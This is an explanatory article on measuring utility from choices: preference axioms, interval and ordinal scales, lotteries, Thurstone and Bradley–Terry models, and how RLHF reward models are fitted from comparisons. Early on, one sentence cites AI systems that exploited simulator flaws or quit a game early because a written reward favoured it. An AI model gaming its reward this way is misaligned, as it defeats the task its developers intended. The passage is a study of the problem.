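# Inferring utility and reward scales for AI systems from choices and pairwise comparisons

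## What does it take for a utility scale to be well defined?

A utility scale assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Economists and philosophers have long used such scales to describe what people want. AI researchers now infer them from choices. A chooser repeatedly picks between two options, and a statistical procedure turns the picks into a score for each option.

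Researchers infer utility scales from choices for two purposes. The first is to train an AI system. People compare the system's outputs, researchers estimate from the comparisons how good people find each output, and the system learns to produce outputs with high estimates. The second is to study the system itself. Researchers offer a language model pairs of outcomes, record which it picks, and work out what utilities, if any, would account for the picks. Both uses involve much the same arithmetic, and the results are meaningful under much the same conditions.

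The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a reward, a number that training pushes it to increase. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines the goal as a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected discounted return, meaning the total reward, averaged over what might happen, with later rewards counting for less. Writing the reward function is hard. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of choosing one for a household robot, and cites systems that exploited flaws in a simulator, or quit a game early, because the reward as written favoured it. RLHF replaces the written function with a learned one. People give feedback, often by choosing the better of two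 responses. Researchers use that feedback to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how good a response is, and then train the system to score well on the reward model. (Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly.) The reward in RLHF is therefore an estimated utility, including any errors in the estimate.

### Preferences, complete and transitive

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines an agent as preferring A to B when it takes A to be more desirable or choice-worthy than B. This definition compares the options without specifying how desirable each one is. Amounts of desirability can be assigned only if the agent's comparisons are coherent in the right way.

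A well-defined utility scale first requires preferences to be complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, C is at least as good as A. Transitivity rules out cycles of strict preference, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

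Whether an agent's preferences are complete depends largely on what "preference" means. Many economists work with revealed preferences, which they attribute to an agent on the basis of its choices. On that reading, completeness is automatic whenever the agent has to choose. But consider a questionnaire that asks whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone with no view will still tick a box if the form requires it. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, so for them the tick is very weak evidence of a preference. Many also deny that rationality requires completeness, and some hold that the gaps arise because certain values have no common measure. A common compromise, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, requires only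 that an agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without breaking any other rule.

Forced-choice questions cannot reveal that an AI system's preferences are incomplete, because they do not let the system answer "neither" or "cannot compare."

Transitivity is easier to test, since a cycle can show up in the answers. The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose an agent finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. If it starts with A, it is willing to swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little money to swap C for A. It ends up with what it started with, minus the money, even though it was happy to make every trade. Critics answer with cases in which the relevant feature changes from pair to pair. A buyer may compare cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on looks, so the three preferences may form a cycle.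 The philosopher John Broome replies that if the comparison changes how the buyer sees a car, a full description of the option should include this, which removes the cycle. But an observer who may redescribe the options freely can explain away any cycle.

### Which statements survive a change of numbers?

Even when an agent's preferences are coherent and each outcome has been assigned a utility, the particular numbers are partly arbitrary. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, compares utilities with masses. A stone's mass is not any single number, because the gram and kilogram scales represent the same mass with different numbers. Many different sets of utilities can likewise represent the same facts about how good things are for someone. A statement about utilities is worth making only if it stays true when one such set replaces another.

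The psychologist S. S. Stevens, in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing the information they represent.

We can change the numbers on an ordinal scale in any way that keeps their order. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, and it would rank them just as well if 1,000 replaced the 10. We can therefore use it to say that one mineral is harder than another, but not that it is twice as hard, or that one difference in hardness is larger than another.

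The only changes allowed on an interval scale are multiplying every number by the same positive constant and adding the same constant to every number. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is one such change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the two readings are 140 and 86, and their ratio is about 1.63 instead of 2. Ratios of differences do not change. The rise from 30 to 60 degrees Celsius is three times the rise from 20 to 30, and in Fahrenheit those rises are 54 and 18 degrees, which is still a ratio of 3.

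On a ratio scale, the zero is fixed rather than chosen by convention, and the only change of scale allowed is multiplication by a positive constant. Length is the standard example. A plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

Stevens gave a quick way to tell the scales apart. If you can add a constant to the numbers and they still serve their purpose, the scale is not a ratio scale. If you can square or cube them and they still serve their purpose, it is not even an interval scale.

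The distinction matters when taking an average, because averaging assumes that equal steps in the numbers represent equal steps in the thing measured. When people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think that going from 5 to 6 takes the same increase in conviction as going from 6 to 7. Stevens thought that, strictly speaking, means should not be used on such data. But he saw no good in banning them, because they often led to useful results, and he recommended caution in drawing conclusions from them.

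### What choices among sure things fix

The simplest data are an agent's choices among a finite number of outcomes, each of which it would get for certain. If the preferences behind the choices are complete and transitive, there is a utility function that gives one outcome at least as high a number as a second exactly when the agent finds the first at least as good. If the preferences are incomplete or intransitive, no such function exists.

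To construct the scale, we can assign each outcome the number of outcomes on the list, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If B is at least as good as A, then by transitivity B is also at least as good as every outcome that A is at least as good as, so B's count is no lower than A's. If B is strictly better, B's count is higher because it includes B itself and A's does not. Completeness guarantees that the agent compares every pair, so no comparison is missing from the counts.

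If an agent ranks five outcomes with no ties, we can assign them utilities of 1 to 5, but 1, 2, 3, 4 and 900 would represent the same preferences equally well. Choices among guaranteed outcomes identify a utility function only up to changes that preserve the order, so the scale is ordinal. Once the agent has compared every pair, more choices of the same kind will not improve the scale.

An order over outcomes is enough to predict which of two sure outcomes an agent will choose, but not enough for choices that involve risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory gives an example. One gamble gives an even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The average utilities are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, so the new numbers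 are equally valid on an ordinal scale. But the second gamble now averages 5 and looks better.

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning. A policy's outcomes are usually uncertain, and training selects the policy with the highest average return. Training on two reward functions that rank outcomes in the same order can therefore select different policies. If people's comparisons fix only an order, the policy that training selects depends on something besides those comparisons.

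### How lotteries supply the missing distances

Turning an order into a scale with meaningful gaps requires a richer set of choices. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, suggested in 1926 that gambles would be enough, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed the suggestion into a theorem in 1944. The method is to offer the agent a lottery, an option that yields different outcomes with stated probabilities, and to use the probabilities to measure the gaps between outcomes.

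Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and must choose between getting B for certain and a lottery between A and C. It will choose B when the chance of A is tiny and the lottery when A is nearly certain, and at some probability in between it will be indifferent. Suppose this happens when the lottery gives a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. If we set the utility of A at 1 and of C at 0, the lottery's expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Since the agent is indifferent, B must also have a utility of 0.7, which places it seven tenths of the way from C to A.

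The choice of 1 and 0 for the end points was arbitrary. If we multiply each utility by 5 and add 10, the utilities become 15, 13.5 and 10. The lottery is then worth 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 10 = 13.5, which still matches B. Squaring the original utilities would break the match, because B would be worth 0.49 while the lottery would still be worth 0.7.

| Scale | A | B | C | Gap A–B divided by gap B–C | A divided by B | Value of the lottery |
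|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.43 | 1.43 | 0.7 |
| Times 5, plus 10 | 15 | 13.5 | 10 | 0.43 | 1.11 | 13.5 |
| Squared | 1 | 0.49 | 0 | 1.04 | 2.04 | 0.7 |

In the first two rows, the step from B up to A is 0.43 times the step from C up to B, and this ratio reflects the agent's preferences. The ratio of A's value to B's changes from 1.43 to 1.11 when only the labels change, so "A is 43% better than B" has no meaning here. The last row preserves the order but puts the lottery well above B, which contradicts the agent's indifference between them. The lottery data therefore rule out this row, though choices among sure things would not have.

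All this assumes that the agent values a lottery at its expected utility, which is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem replaces this assumption with conditions on the agent's preferences. Completeness and transitivity must now hold over lotteries as well as outcomes, and there are two further conditions.

Continuity requires that if the agent ranks B between A and C, some lottery over A and C is as good to it as B. This rules out outcomes so bad that the agent would never accept even a tiny chance of them in exchange for something better. Independence requires that the agent ignore what two lotteries have in common. If it finds X at least as good as Y, it must find a lottery between X and Z at least as good as the same lottery with Y in place of X, whatever Z and the odds are.

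By the theorem, an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if we can assign utilities to the outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. These utilities form an interval scale because they are unique up to a positive linear transformation, such as multiplying every utility by 5 and adding 10.

In outline, the proof gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Continuity means that the agent is indifferent between any other outcome and some lottery over those two, and the chance of the best outcome in that lottery is the outcome's utility. Independence means that the agent likes a lottery exactly as much after each prize is swapped for its matching lottery. After the swaps, only the best and worst outcomes remain, and the total chance of the best outcome is the original lottery's expected utility. In the example,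 an even lottery between A and B becomes an 85% chance of A and a 15% chance of C, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85.

Both new conditions have critics. Many people object to continuity by saying that no chance of death, however small, would be worth accepting for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry answers that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small chance of death. This seems right about how people behave, but it doesn't answer someone who would refuse both the gamble and the walk across the street.

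In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a harder test of independence. In one version, one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn, and people choose between a sure $2,400 and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on tickets 35 to 100. Many people take the sure $2,400. If tickets 35 to 100 are then changed to pay nothing under either option, the choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people now choose the chance of $2,500. Independence implies that the change should make no difference, because it was identical for both options.

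No assignment of utilities fits this pattern. If u is utility, the first choice requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second requires it to be less. People disagree about whether the pattern is irrational, but this hardly matters for measurement. An agent that chooses this way has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility scale, even if it ranks all four options consistently, so any such scale a researcher computes for it is made up.

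### What the interval scale measures

Even when an agent satisfies all four conditions, there is an old dispute over what its numbers measure. The agent in the example wanted a 70% chance of A before it would give up B. It would make the same choices if B were seven tenths of the way from C to A in value, or if B were only halfway and the agent wanted better odds because it dislikes gambling.

For this reason some theorists confine the scale to the lotteries it came from. *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern*, an encyclopedia article, holds that the utility is cardinal (meaning that its differences count) only with respect to lotteries. *Expected utility* (2002) recounts that the statistician Leonard Savage warned against confusing these utilities with an older notion of utility for riskless situations, and that the economist Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless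 concept". The decision theorist Peter Wakker observed that game theorists already use the numbers as a unit of exchange between players, and that this is as open to dispute as applying them to welfare or to any choice under certainty. One can take his point as a reason to allow wider uses of the numbers, or as a reason to doubt the game-theoretic use, which had seemed safe. Either way, anyone who treats a difference on a lottery-based scale as a measure of strength of feeling adds the assumption that attitudes to risk do not distort the scale.

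One can treat utility as basic and say that an agent ought to prefer whatever has more of it. Alternatively, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, one can treat preferences as basic and derive the utility function from them. The theorem requires only the second reading. It supports the claim that an agent chooses as if it were maximising some function, which is weaker than the claim that the agent contains or consults that function. For a language model in particular, choices alone can support only the weaker claim.

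The scale has two further limits, however good the data are. First, it has no natural zero, so a utility of 0 does not mean an outcome is neutral, and a negative utility does not mean it is bad. A ratio scale would need an outcome that is neutral for a reason independent of the numbering, and lottery choices do not supply one. Second, the numbers cannot be compared across agents. Two people who agree on every lottery over three holidays could have identical utility functions, even if one would love the best holiday and the other finds it only the least dreary. A researcher who wants to add up scores from several people must get a common unit from another source.

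Finally, the theorem concerns an agent with preferences over every possible mixture of outcomes, which is an infinite set, but real data are finite. If the agent refuses to trade B for a 60% chance of A but accepts an 80% chance, we know only that B's utility lies between 0.6 and 0.8, though more questions can narrow the range.

The first of three questions to ask about any utility scale inferred from choices is whether the scale exists. It exists only if the chooser's preferences satisfy the relevant conditions. Fitting a scale doesn't show that they do, because the procedure will usually produce scores even for a chooser that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Checking the conditions requires separate tests, such as those economists run on how people spend a budget as prices change.

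How far the data determine a utility scale is a problem of identification, which Rawat describes as whether data can distinguish the true model from rivals that would have produced the same observations. Choices among sure outcomes determine an order, and choices among lotteries determine an interval scale. Much of the preference data in AI consists of comparisons without lotteries. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual tool for such data, estimates the distances between options from how often one is chosen over another.

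Another question is whether the scale applies beyond the choices used to infer it. A scale may fit every answer an agent gave but not fit the same agent's choices when there is no risk or the question is worded differently.

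## How are pairwise comparisons turned into numbers?

Without lotteries, a chooser who never wavered would reveal only an order. Real choosers are less regular. The same person may pick A one day and B the next, and different people may disagree about the same pair. Researchers get distances from this irregularity. An option that beats its rival 95% of the time gets a score much further above it than an option that wins 55% of the time. (To say that A beats B means only that the chooser picks A.)

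Researchers first collect comparisons and count how often each option beats each of the others. They then assume a noise model, which gives the probability that option A beats option B given their scores. The model lets them calculate the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed results given a set of scores. They search for the scores that maximize the likelihood, then check how well those scores predict comparisons left out of the search.

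### Three models of a noisy choice

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), used the example of judging handwriting. The same specimen looks better on some occasions than on others. Thurstone treated the excellence a judge perceives as a draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the specimen's score, and supposed that the judge picks the specimen with the higher draw. Then

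P(A beats B) = Φ( (s(A) − s(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2r σ(A) σ(B)) )

Here s is an option's score, σ is the standard deviation of its draws, and r is the correlation between the two draws. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the draws. Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below the point z standard deviations above the mean.

This formula has too many unknowns to solve if every pair can have its own correlation, because each new win rate adds another unknown. Thurstone therefore set out five cases with different simplifying assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, the draws are uncorrelated and every option has the same standard deviation. If we use that standard deviation as the unit, the formula becomes Φ((s(A) − s(B)) / √2). Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling".

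The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a positive strength, π, and says that

P(A beats B) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

In the Bradley-Terry model, an option of strength 3 beats an option of strength 1 three times in four. If we define an option's score s as the natural logarithm of its strength, the log-odds of A beating B equal s(A) − s(B), so the chance that A wins is logistic(s(A) − s(B)), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 for rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

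In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the chance of choosing an option from a menu of any size is its strength divided by the total strength of everything on the menu. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, adding an option of strength 2 lowers A's share from 75% to 50% and B's from 25% to about 17%, but the chooser still picks A three times as often as B. With only two options, Luce's rule is the Bradley–Terry model. Larger menus are a stricter test of the rule, and real choices sometimes violate it.

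The three proposals differ in what they assume about noise. Thurstone assumed normal draws. Bradley–Terry follows from the same model if the draws instead come from Gumbel distributions with equal spread, which are lopsided bell curves with a longer upper tail. Hamilton and colleagues recount Thompson and Singh's 1967 psychological argument for each distribution. If an impression of quality is the average of many small sensations, it will be roughly normal, whereas if it is the strongest of them, it will usually follow a Gumbel distribution. Luce assumed nothing about draws and stated his rule directly as a condition on choice probabilities.

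Pairwise data provide little evidence about which account of the noise is right. Other kinds of noise, such as exponential draws, also lead to exactly the Bradley–Terry formula, and Hamilton and colleagues report that fitted Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models are usually very similar.

The noise can come from differences between judges rather than from any one judge's uncertainty. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that each person judging an AI system's responses would always answer a given question the same way, but that judges have different biases. The randomness then comes from which judge sees the pair, and a win rate of 75% means that three quarters of the judges prefer A. Thurstone had also considered pooling a group of judges who each see a pair once. He thought a normal distribution was a safe assumption there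 only "if the group is not split in some curious way". A population with two opposed factions would not meet this condition.

### A worked example

Suppose A beats B in 75% of comparisons, and B beats C in 75%. Nobody has yet compared A with C.

Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. A 75% win rate means odds of 3 to 1, so under Bradley–Terry, A's score is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 above B's, and B's is 1.10 above C's. The gap from A to C is therefore 2.20. Adding the gaps multiplies the odds, so A's odds against C are 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, a predicted win rate of 90%.

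Thurstone's Case V uses the point below which 75% of a normal distribution lies, which is 0.67 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by √2 gives a gap of 0.95 between A and B, and the same between B and C. The gap from A to C is 1.91, and Φ(1.91 / √2) is about 0.91.

| Model | Unit | Gap A–B | Gap A–C | Predicted wins for A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | log-odds | 1.10 | 2.20 | 90% |
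| Thurstone, equal variances | standard deviation of one option's draws | 0.95 | 1.91 | 91% |
| Thurstone, equal variances | standard deviation of the difference between two draws | 0.67 | 1.35 | 91% |

The models' predictions are so close that it would take nearly 3,000 comparisons of A with C to separate the predictions by two standard errors. But far fewer comparisons could provide strong evidence against both models. If A beat C in only 75 of 100 comparisons, the result would be five standard errors below the 90 wins that Bradley–Terry predicts, and even further below Thurstone's 91. Choosing different scores would not make either model fit, because the first two win rates have already fixed the gaps between the scores.

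### Finding the scores that fit best

With more options and unequal numbers of comparisons, the win rates will rarely agree exactly on a set of gaps, and researchers look for the best compromise. Let w(i, j) be the number of times option i beat option j. If the comparisons are independent, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all the individual results. Its logarithm is easier to work with and peaks at the same scores. For Bradley–Terry, *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) writes it in a form equivalent to

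log-likelihood = sum over all i and j of w(i, j) × ln logistic(s(i) − s(j))

For A and B alone, with A winning 75 of 100 comparisons, a gap of 0 between their scores gives a log-likelihood of −69.3, and a gap of 2 gives −62.7. The log-likelihood is highest at a gap of 1.10, where it is −56.2.

At the peak, each option's expected number of wins under the model equals the number it actually won. This suggests a simple way to find the scores, which starts by giving every option a strength of 1. Each round adds up 1 / (the option's strength + its opponent's strength) over all of an option's comparisons, then divides the option's number of wins by this sum to get its new strength. The rounds repeat until the strengths almost stop changing. If A beat B 75 times and lost 25 times, the first round gives A a strength of 75 / 50 = 1.5 and B a strength of 25 / 50 = 0.5, which is already the right ratio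 of 3 to 1.

A less welcome consequence is that the fitted scores depend only on how often each pair met and each option's total number of wins. Suppose that A once beat B, B once beat C, and C once beat A. Reversing all three results leaves every total unchanged, so the scores do not change either. The same is true however many such cycles the data contain, although cycles would show that the chooser has no utility scale.

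For example, suppose someone compares each pair 100 times, and A beats B, B beats C and A beats C 75 times each. A has 150 wins, B has 100 and C has 50. The best-fitting gaps between A and B and between B and C are about 0.76 each. They predict 68 wins for A over B, 68 for B over C and 82 for A over C, instead of the actual 75 for each pair. A second chooser with results of exactly 68, 68 and 82 would have the same totals and therefore get the same scores, even though Bradley–Terry describes the second chooser almost perfectly and the first one badly.

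The last step is to test the scores on comparisons that were not used to fit them. The hardest tests leave out every comparison of some pairs. If we had only the results for A–B and B–C, two score gaps could match any two win rates strictly between 0% and 100%, so a perfect fit would be no evidence for the model. But those two gaps add up to the gap between A and C, which gives a predicted A–C win rate that we can check against new comparisons. Larger sets of options allow many more of these tests, because ten options form 45 pairs but have only nine independent gaps.

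Researchers usually test the scores by their accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the option with the higher score won. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't test the size of the gaps between them. Sun and colleagues argue that the correct order is enough when the scores are used only to pick the best response. To test the gaps as well, researchers can compute the log-likelihood of the held-out comparisons. A confident wrong prediction lowers the log-likelihood more than a less confident one.

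### What sets the zero and the unit

All these formulas depend only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no predicted win rate, so the data cannot determine where zero is. Researchers set it by convention, such as by giving one option a score of 0 or making the scores sum to 0. Similarly, multiplying all the strengths π by the same constant changes no predicted win rate. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) therefore requires the strengths to sum to 1.

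The unit comes from the assumed noise. In either model, doubling both the gaps and the spread of the draws would leave every win rate unchanged. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's Case V therefore set the spread to a standard value, so each measures gaps in multiples of its own noise. This is why a win rate of 75% appears as 1.10, 0.95 and 0.67 in the table.

Fitted gaps are hard to compare across choosers because their unit depends on how much each chooser's impressions fluctuate. Suppose two judges see the same difference in quality between A and B, but the second judge's impressions fluctuate half as much. If the first picks A 75% of the time, then under Bradley–Terry the second will pick A 90% of the time, and their fitted gaps will be 1.10 and 2.20. Even for a single chooser, a gap may not measure strength of preference.

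The unit can also vary along a single scale. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagined three handwriting specimens, A, B and C. The spread of judges' opinions is 1.5 times as large for B as for A, and 1.5 times as large for C as for B. B beats A in 71% of comparisons, and C beats B in 71%. With these spreads, the gap in scores from B to C is 1.5 times the gap from A to B, whereas a model that assumes equal spreads would make the two gaps equal. Researchers can try to estimate a separate spread for each option, but by Thurstone's count this takes at least four options.

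In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone conceded that his unit was "frankly subjective", but said the method still provides "formal checks of internal consistency". One such check is comparing A with C in the worked example, which can reveal that the scores fail to predict choices. Even if the scores pass, checks of this kind cannot establish that the unit of noise is also a unit of value.

### When no finite scores fit best

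Extreme win rates give poor estimates of the gap between two options. Under Bradley–Terry, one fewer win in 100 lowers the estimated gap from 1.10 to 1.05 if the option had 75 wins, but from 4.60 to 3.89 if it had 99. At 100 wins out of 100, there is no finite estimate.

Suppose A beats B in all ten of their comparisons. The log-likelihood is −1.27 if the gap is 2, −0.07 if it is 5 and −0.0005 if it is 10. It keeps rising towards 0 as the gap grows, so no finite gap maximizes it.

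The same thing can happen to whole groups of options. We can draw the comparisons as a graph, with a point for each option and an arrow from i to j if i beat j at least once. The best-fitting scores are finite and unique, apart from the choice of zero, if and only if the graph is strongly connected, meaning that we can get from any option to any other by following arrows. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) attributes this result to L. R. Ford, who proved it in 1957.

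Suppose people have compared A with B many times, and C with D many times, with some wins each way in both pairs. If nobody has compared A or B with C or D, we can raise the scores of A and B together by any amount without changing the likelihood, so the data can't determine where one pair stands relative to the other. Now suppose someone compares A with C once, and A wins. The comparisons now connect all four items, but the only win between the pairs favors A. Raising A and B together always increases the likelihood, so the best-fitting distance between the pairs is infinite. A single win for C or D over A or B would make it finite.

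Collecting more comparisons makes this less likely. Suppose there are n options, the strongest is at most κ times as strong as the weakest, and people compare each pair at least L times. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* shows that the chance that any pair has a one-sided record is at most n(n − 1) × (κ / (1 + κ))^L. In the worked example, n is 3 and κ is 9, so with 50 comparisons of each pair the chance is at most about 3%. With only ten comparisons of each pair, the bound is above 100% and therefore uninformative.

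Researchers can also force a finite answer by subtracting a penalty for large scores from the log-likelihood. If A has beaten B ten times out of ten and the penalty is half the sum of the squared scores, the best-fitting gap between their scores is 2.13, which gives A an 89% chance of winning. With a tenth of that penalty, the gap is 3.91 and the chance is 98%. The ten wins are good evidence that A is well ahead of B, but the estimate of how far ahead depends on the penalty. In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Butler and Whelan instead use the graph to analyse the data, even when some of the estimates do not exist.

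### From a list of scores to a reward model

Some AI data suit the classical method well. Sun and colleagues cite a public chatbot arena that collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 language models. Each model appeared in over 26,000 comparisons on average, which is plenty for giving each one its own score.

The data for training a reward model are much sparser, because people usually compare each response only once. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from the PRISM dataset. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One language model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the person preferred the second answer. These two answers might never appear in another comparison.

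A separate score for each response would be useless here. No comparisons would link one pair to another, and within each pair the winner's estimated score would be infinite. There would also be no scores for the new responses the system will produce during training.

A reward model replaces the list of scores with a single network, r(x, y), whose one set of adjustable parameters determines the reward for any response y to any prompt x. Researchers usually start from a trained language model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in one model that Liu and colleagues list). They then add a final layer that combines those numbers into a single reward. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, from the Bradley–Terry model. For one comparison it is

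loss = −ln logistic( r(x, chosen response) − r(x, rejected response) )

This loss is the negative log-likelihood of the person's choice, so minimising its average over the dataset is maximum-likelihood fitting. The loss is 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, 0.29 if the chosen response is ahead by 1.10, and 1.39 if it is behind by 1.10. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the chosen response's reward relative to the other's, and each comparison's gradient is scaled by the probability that the reward model gave to the rejected response. That probability is 25% when the chosen response is ahead by 1.10 and 75% when it is behind by 1.10.

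A constant added to both rewards cancels, as before. Since people normally compare responses to the same prompt, a different constant for each prompt would cancel too.

The network can learn reward gaps of a definite size even when nobody sees the same pair twice, because comparisons of similar pairs can replace repeated comparisons of one pair. Suppose people make 100 comparisons, all of different responses, in which exactly one response in each pair cites a source, and they choose that response 75 times. Suppose also that the reward model gives a bonus b to any response that cites a source and nothing for anything else. The log-likelihood is 75 × ln logistic(b) + 25 × ln logistic(−b), which is the same expression as for one pair compared 100 times with the same split. It peaks at b = 1.10. With this value, the reward model can also score a response that nobody has judged.

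A real network uses thousands of features and learns many of them itself, but the principle is the same. Liu and colleagues explain that if the features are fixed and the reward is a weighted sum of them, fitting the reward model is logistic regression (a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes) on the differences between the two responses' features.

The comparisons do not determine which pairs count as similar. Suppose half of the 100 pairs were answers to medical questions, where people chose the response with a source 95% of the time, and half were jokes, where they chose it 55% of the time. A network that treats both kinds of prompt alike will give a source a bonus of 1.10 everywhere. One that separates them will give a bonus of 2.94 for medical answers and 0.20 for jokes. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) observe in *ResponseRank* that, without a direct signal of strength,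 standard RLHF relies entirely on this generalisation between comparisons to learn how strong preferences are. The sizes of the gaps therefore depend on the network's design and earlier training as well as on what people chose.

Sun and colleagues prove that, for a suitable kind of network, the predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. But their theorem assumes that a true reward exists and depends smoothly on the features the network receives. If those features leave out something people care about, collecting more comparisons will not make up for it.

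A flexible network can also have the problem of infinite scores. If it can rank every pair in its training data correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by widening all the gaps between scores, just as the likelihood kept rising when A won every comparison with B. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to go through the training data only once, to avoid overfitting to chance patterns in a particular dataset. Stopping early also limits how wide the gaps grow, much as a penalty would, so the gaps in a finished reward model depend partly on how long it was trained.

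## Does winning more often mean being much better?

The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models both convert a higher win rate into a larger gap in score. This assumes that people choose larger improvements more reliably. Sun and colleagues state a general form of this assumption that covers both models, in which a judge has at least a 50% chance of picking the truly better response, and that chance grows with the difference in true reward.

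Psychologists have relied on the same idea since the nineteenth century, when Gustav Fechner built scales of sensation from how often people notice a difference. People tell a 1 kg weight from a 2 kg weight more reliably than from a 1.05 kg weight. We can use a balance to confirm that the more noticeable difference in weight is also the larger one, but we have no comparable way to measure the quality of a response.

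### Debreu's case for reading sizes from win rates

The best case for the assumption comes from the economist Gerard Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), which gives conditions under which choice frequencies yield an interval scale, whatever the shape of the noise. On this scale, A beats B at least as often as C beats D exactly when A's utility lead over B is at least as large as C's lead over D.

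Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, set out Debreu's conditions. The central one is the quadruple condition:

If A beats B at least as often as C beats D, then A beats C at least as often as B beats D.

Any scale of this kind must satisfy this condition. If u(A) − u(B) is at least u(C) − u(D), then adding u(B) − u(C) to both sides shows that u(A) − u(C) is at least u(B) − u(D).

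The quadruple condition can fail, as it does for the earlier chooser who picks A over B, B over C and A over C 75% of the time each. A does equally well against B and C, so B and C should be evenly matched, but the chooser picks B over C 75% of the time. Bradley–Terry described this chooser badly, and because the condition fails, no other noise curve would have helped.

Under Debreu's other conditions, if one option beats A 60% of the time and another beats it 80% of the time, there must be options that beat A at every rate in between, such as 70%. The rate at which X beats Z must also depend continuously, without sudden jumps, on the rates at which X beats Y and Y beats Z.

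When all the conditions hold, the utilities are unique up to a positive linear transformation, just as they are with lotteries, because we can use win rates to find midpoints. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, B must lie halfway between A and C. If A beats D exactly as often as D beats B, D must lie three quarters of the way up from C to A. Further halving can locate any option as precisely as we like.

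With only a few options, the order of the win rates is consistent with a wide range of utilities. Suppose A beats C 90% of the time, A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 65% of the time. If we set A's utility at 1 and C's at 0, the order only limits B's to between 0 and 0.5. Bradley–Terry can narrow this to about 0.31 only because it assumes a logistic curve.

The theory also needs every win rate to lie strictly between 0% and 100%. In Davidson and Marschak's example, people always take six cents over five cents and $5,000 over nothing. If equal win rates meant equal gaps, the extra cent would be worth as much as the $5,000. The old adage in psychophysics that equally often noticed differences are equal therefore includes the exception "unless noticed always or never". Davidson and Marschak had no worked-out way to include such pairs, so they restricted the theory to sets of options in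 which no option always beats another.

### Noticeable differences and important ones

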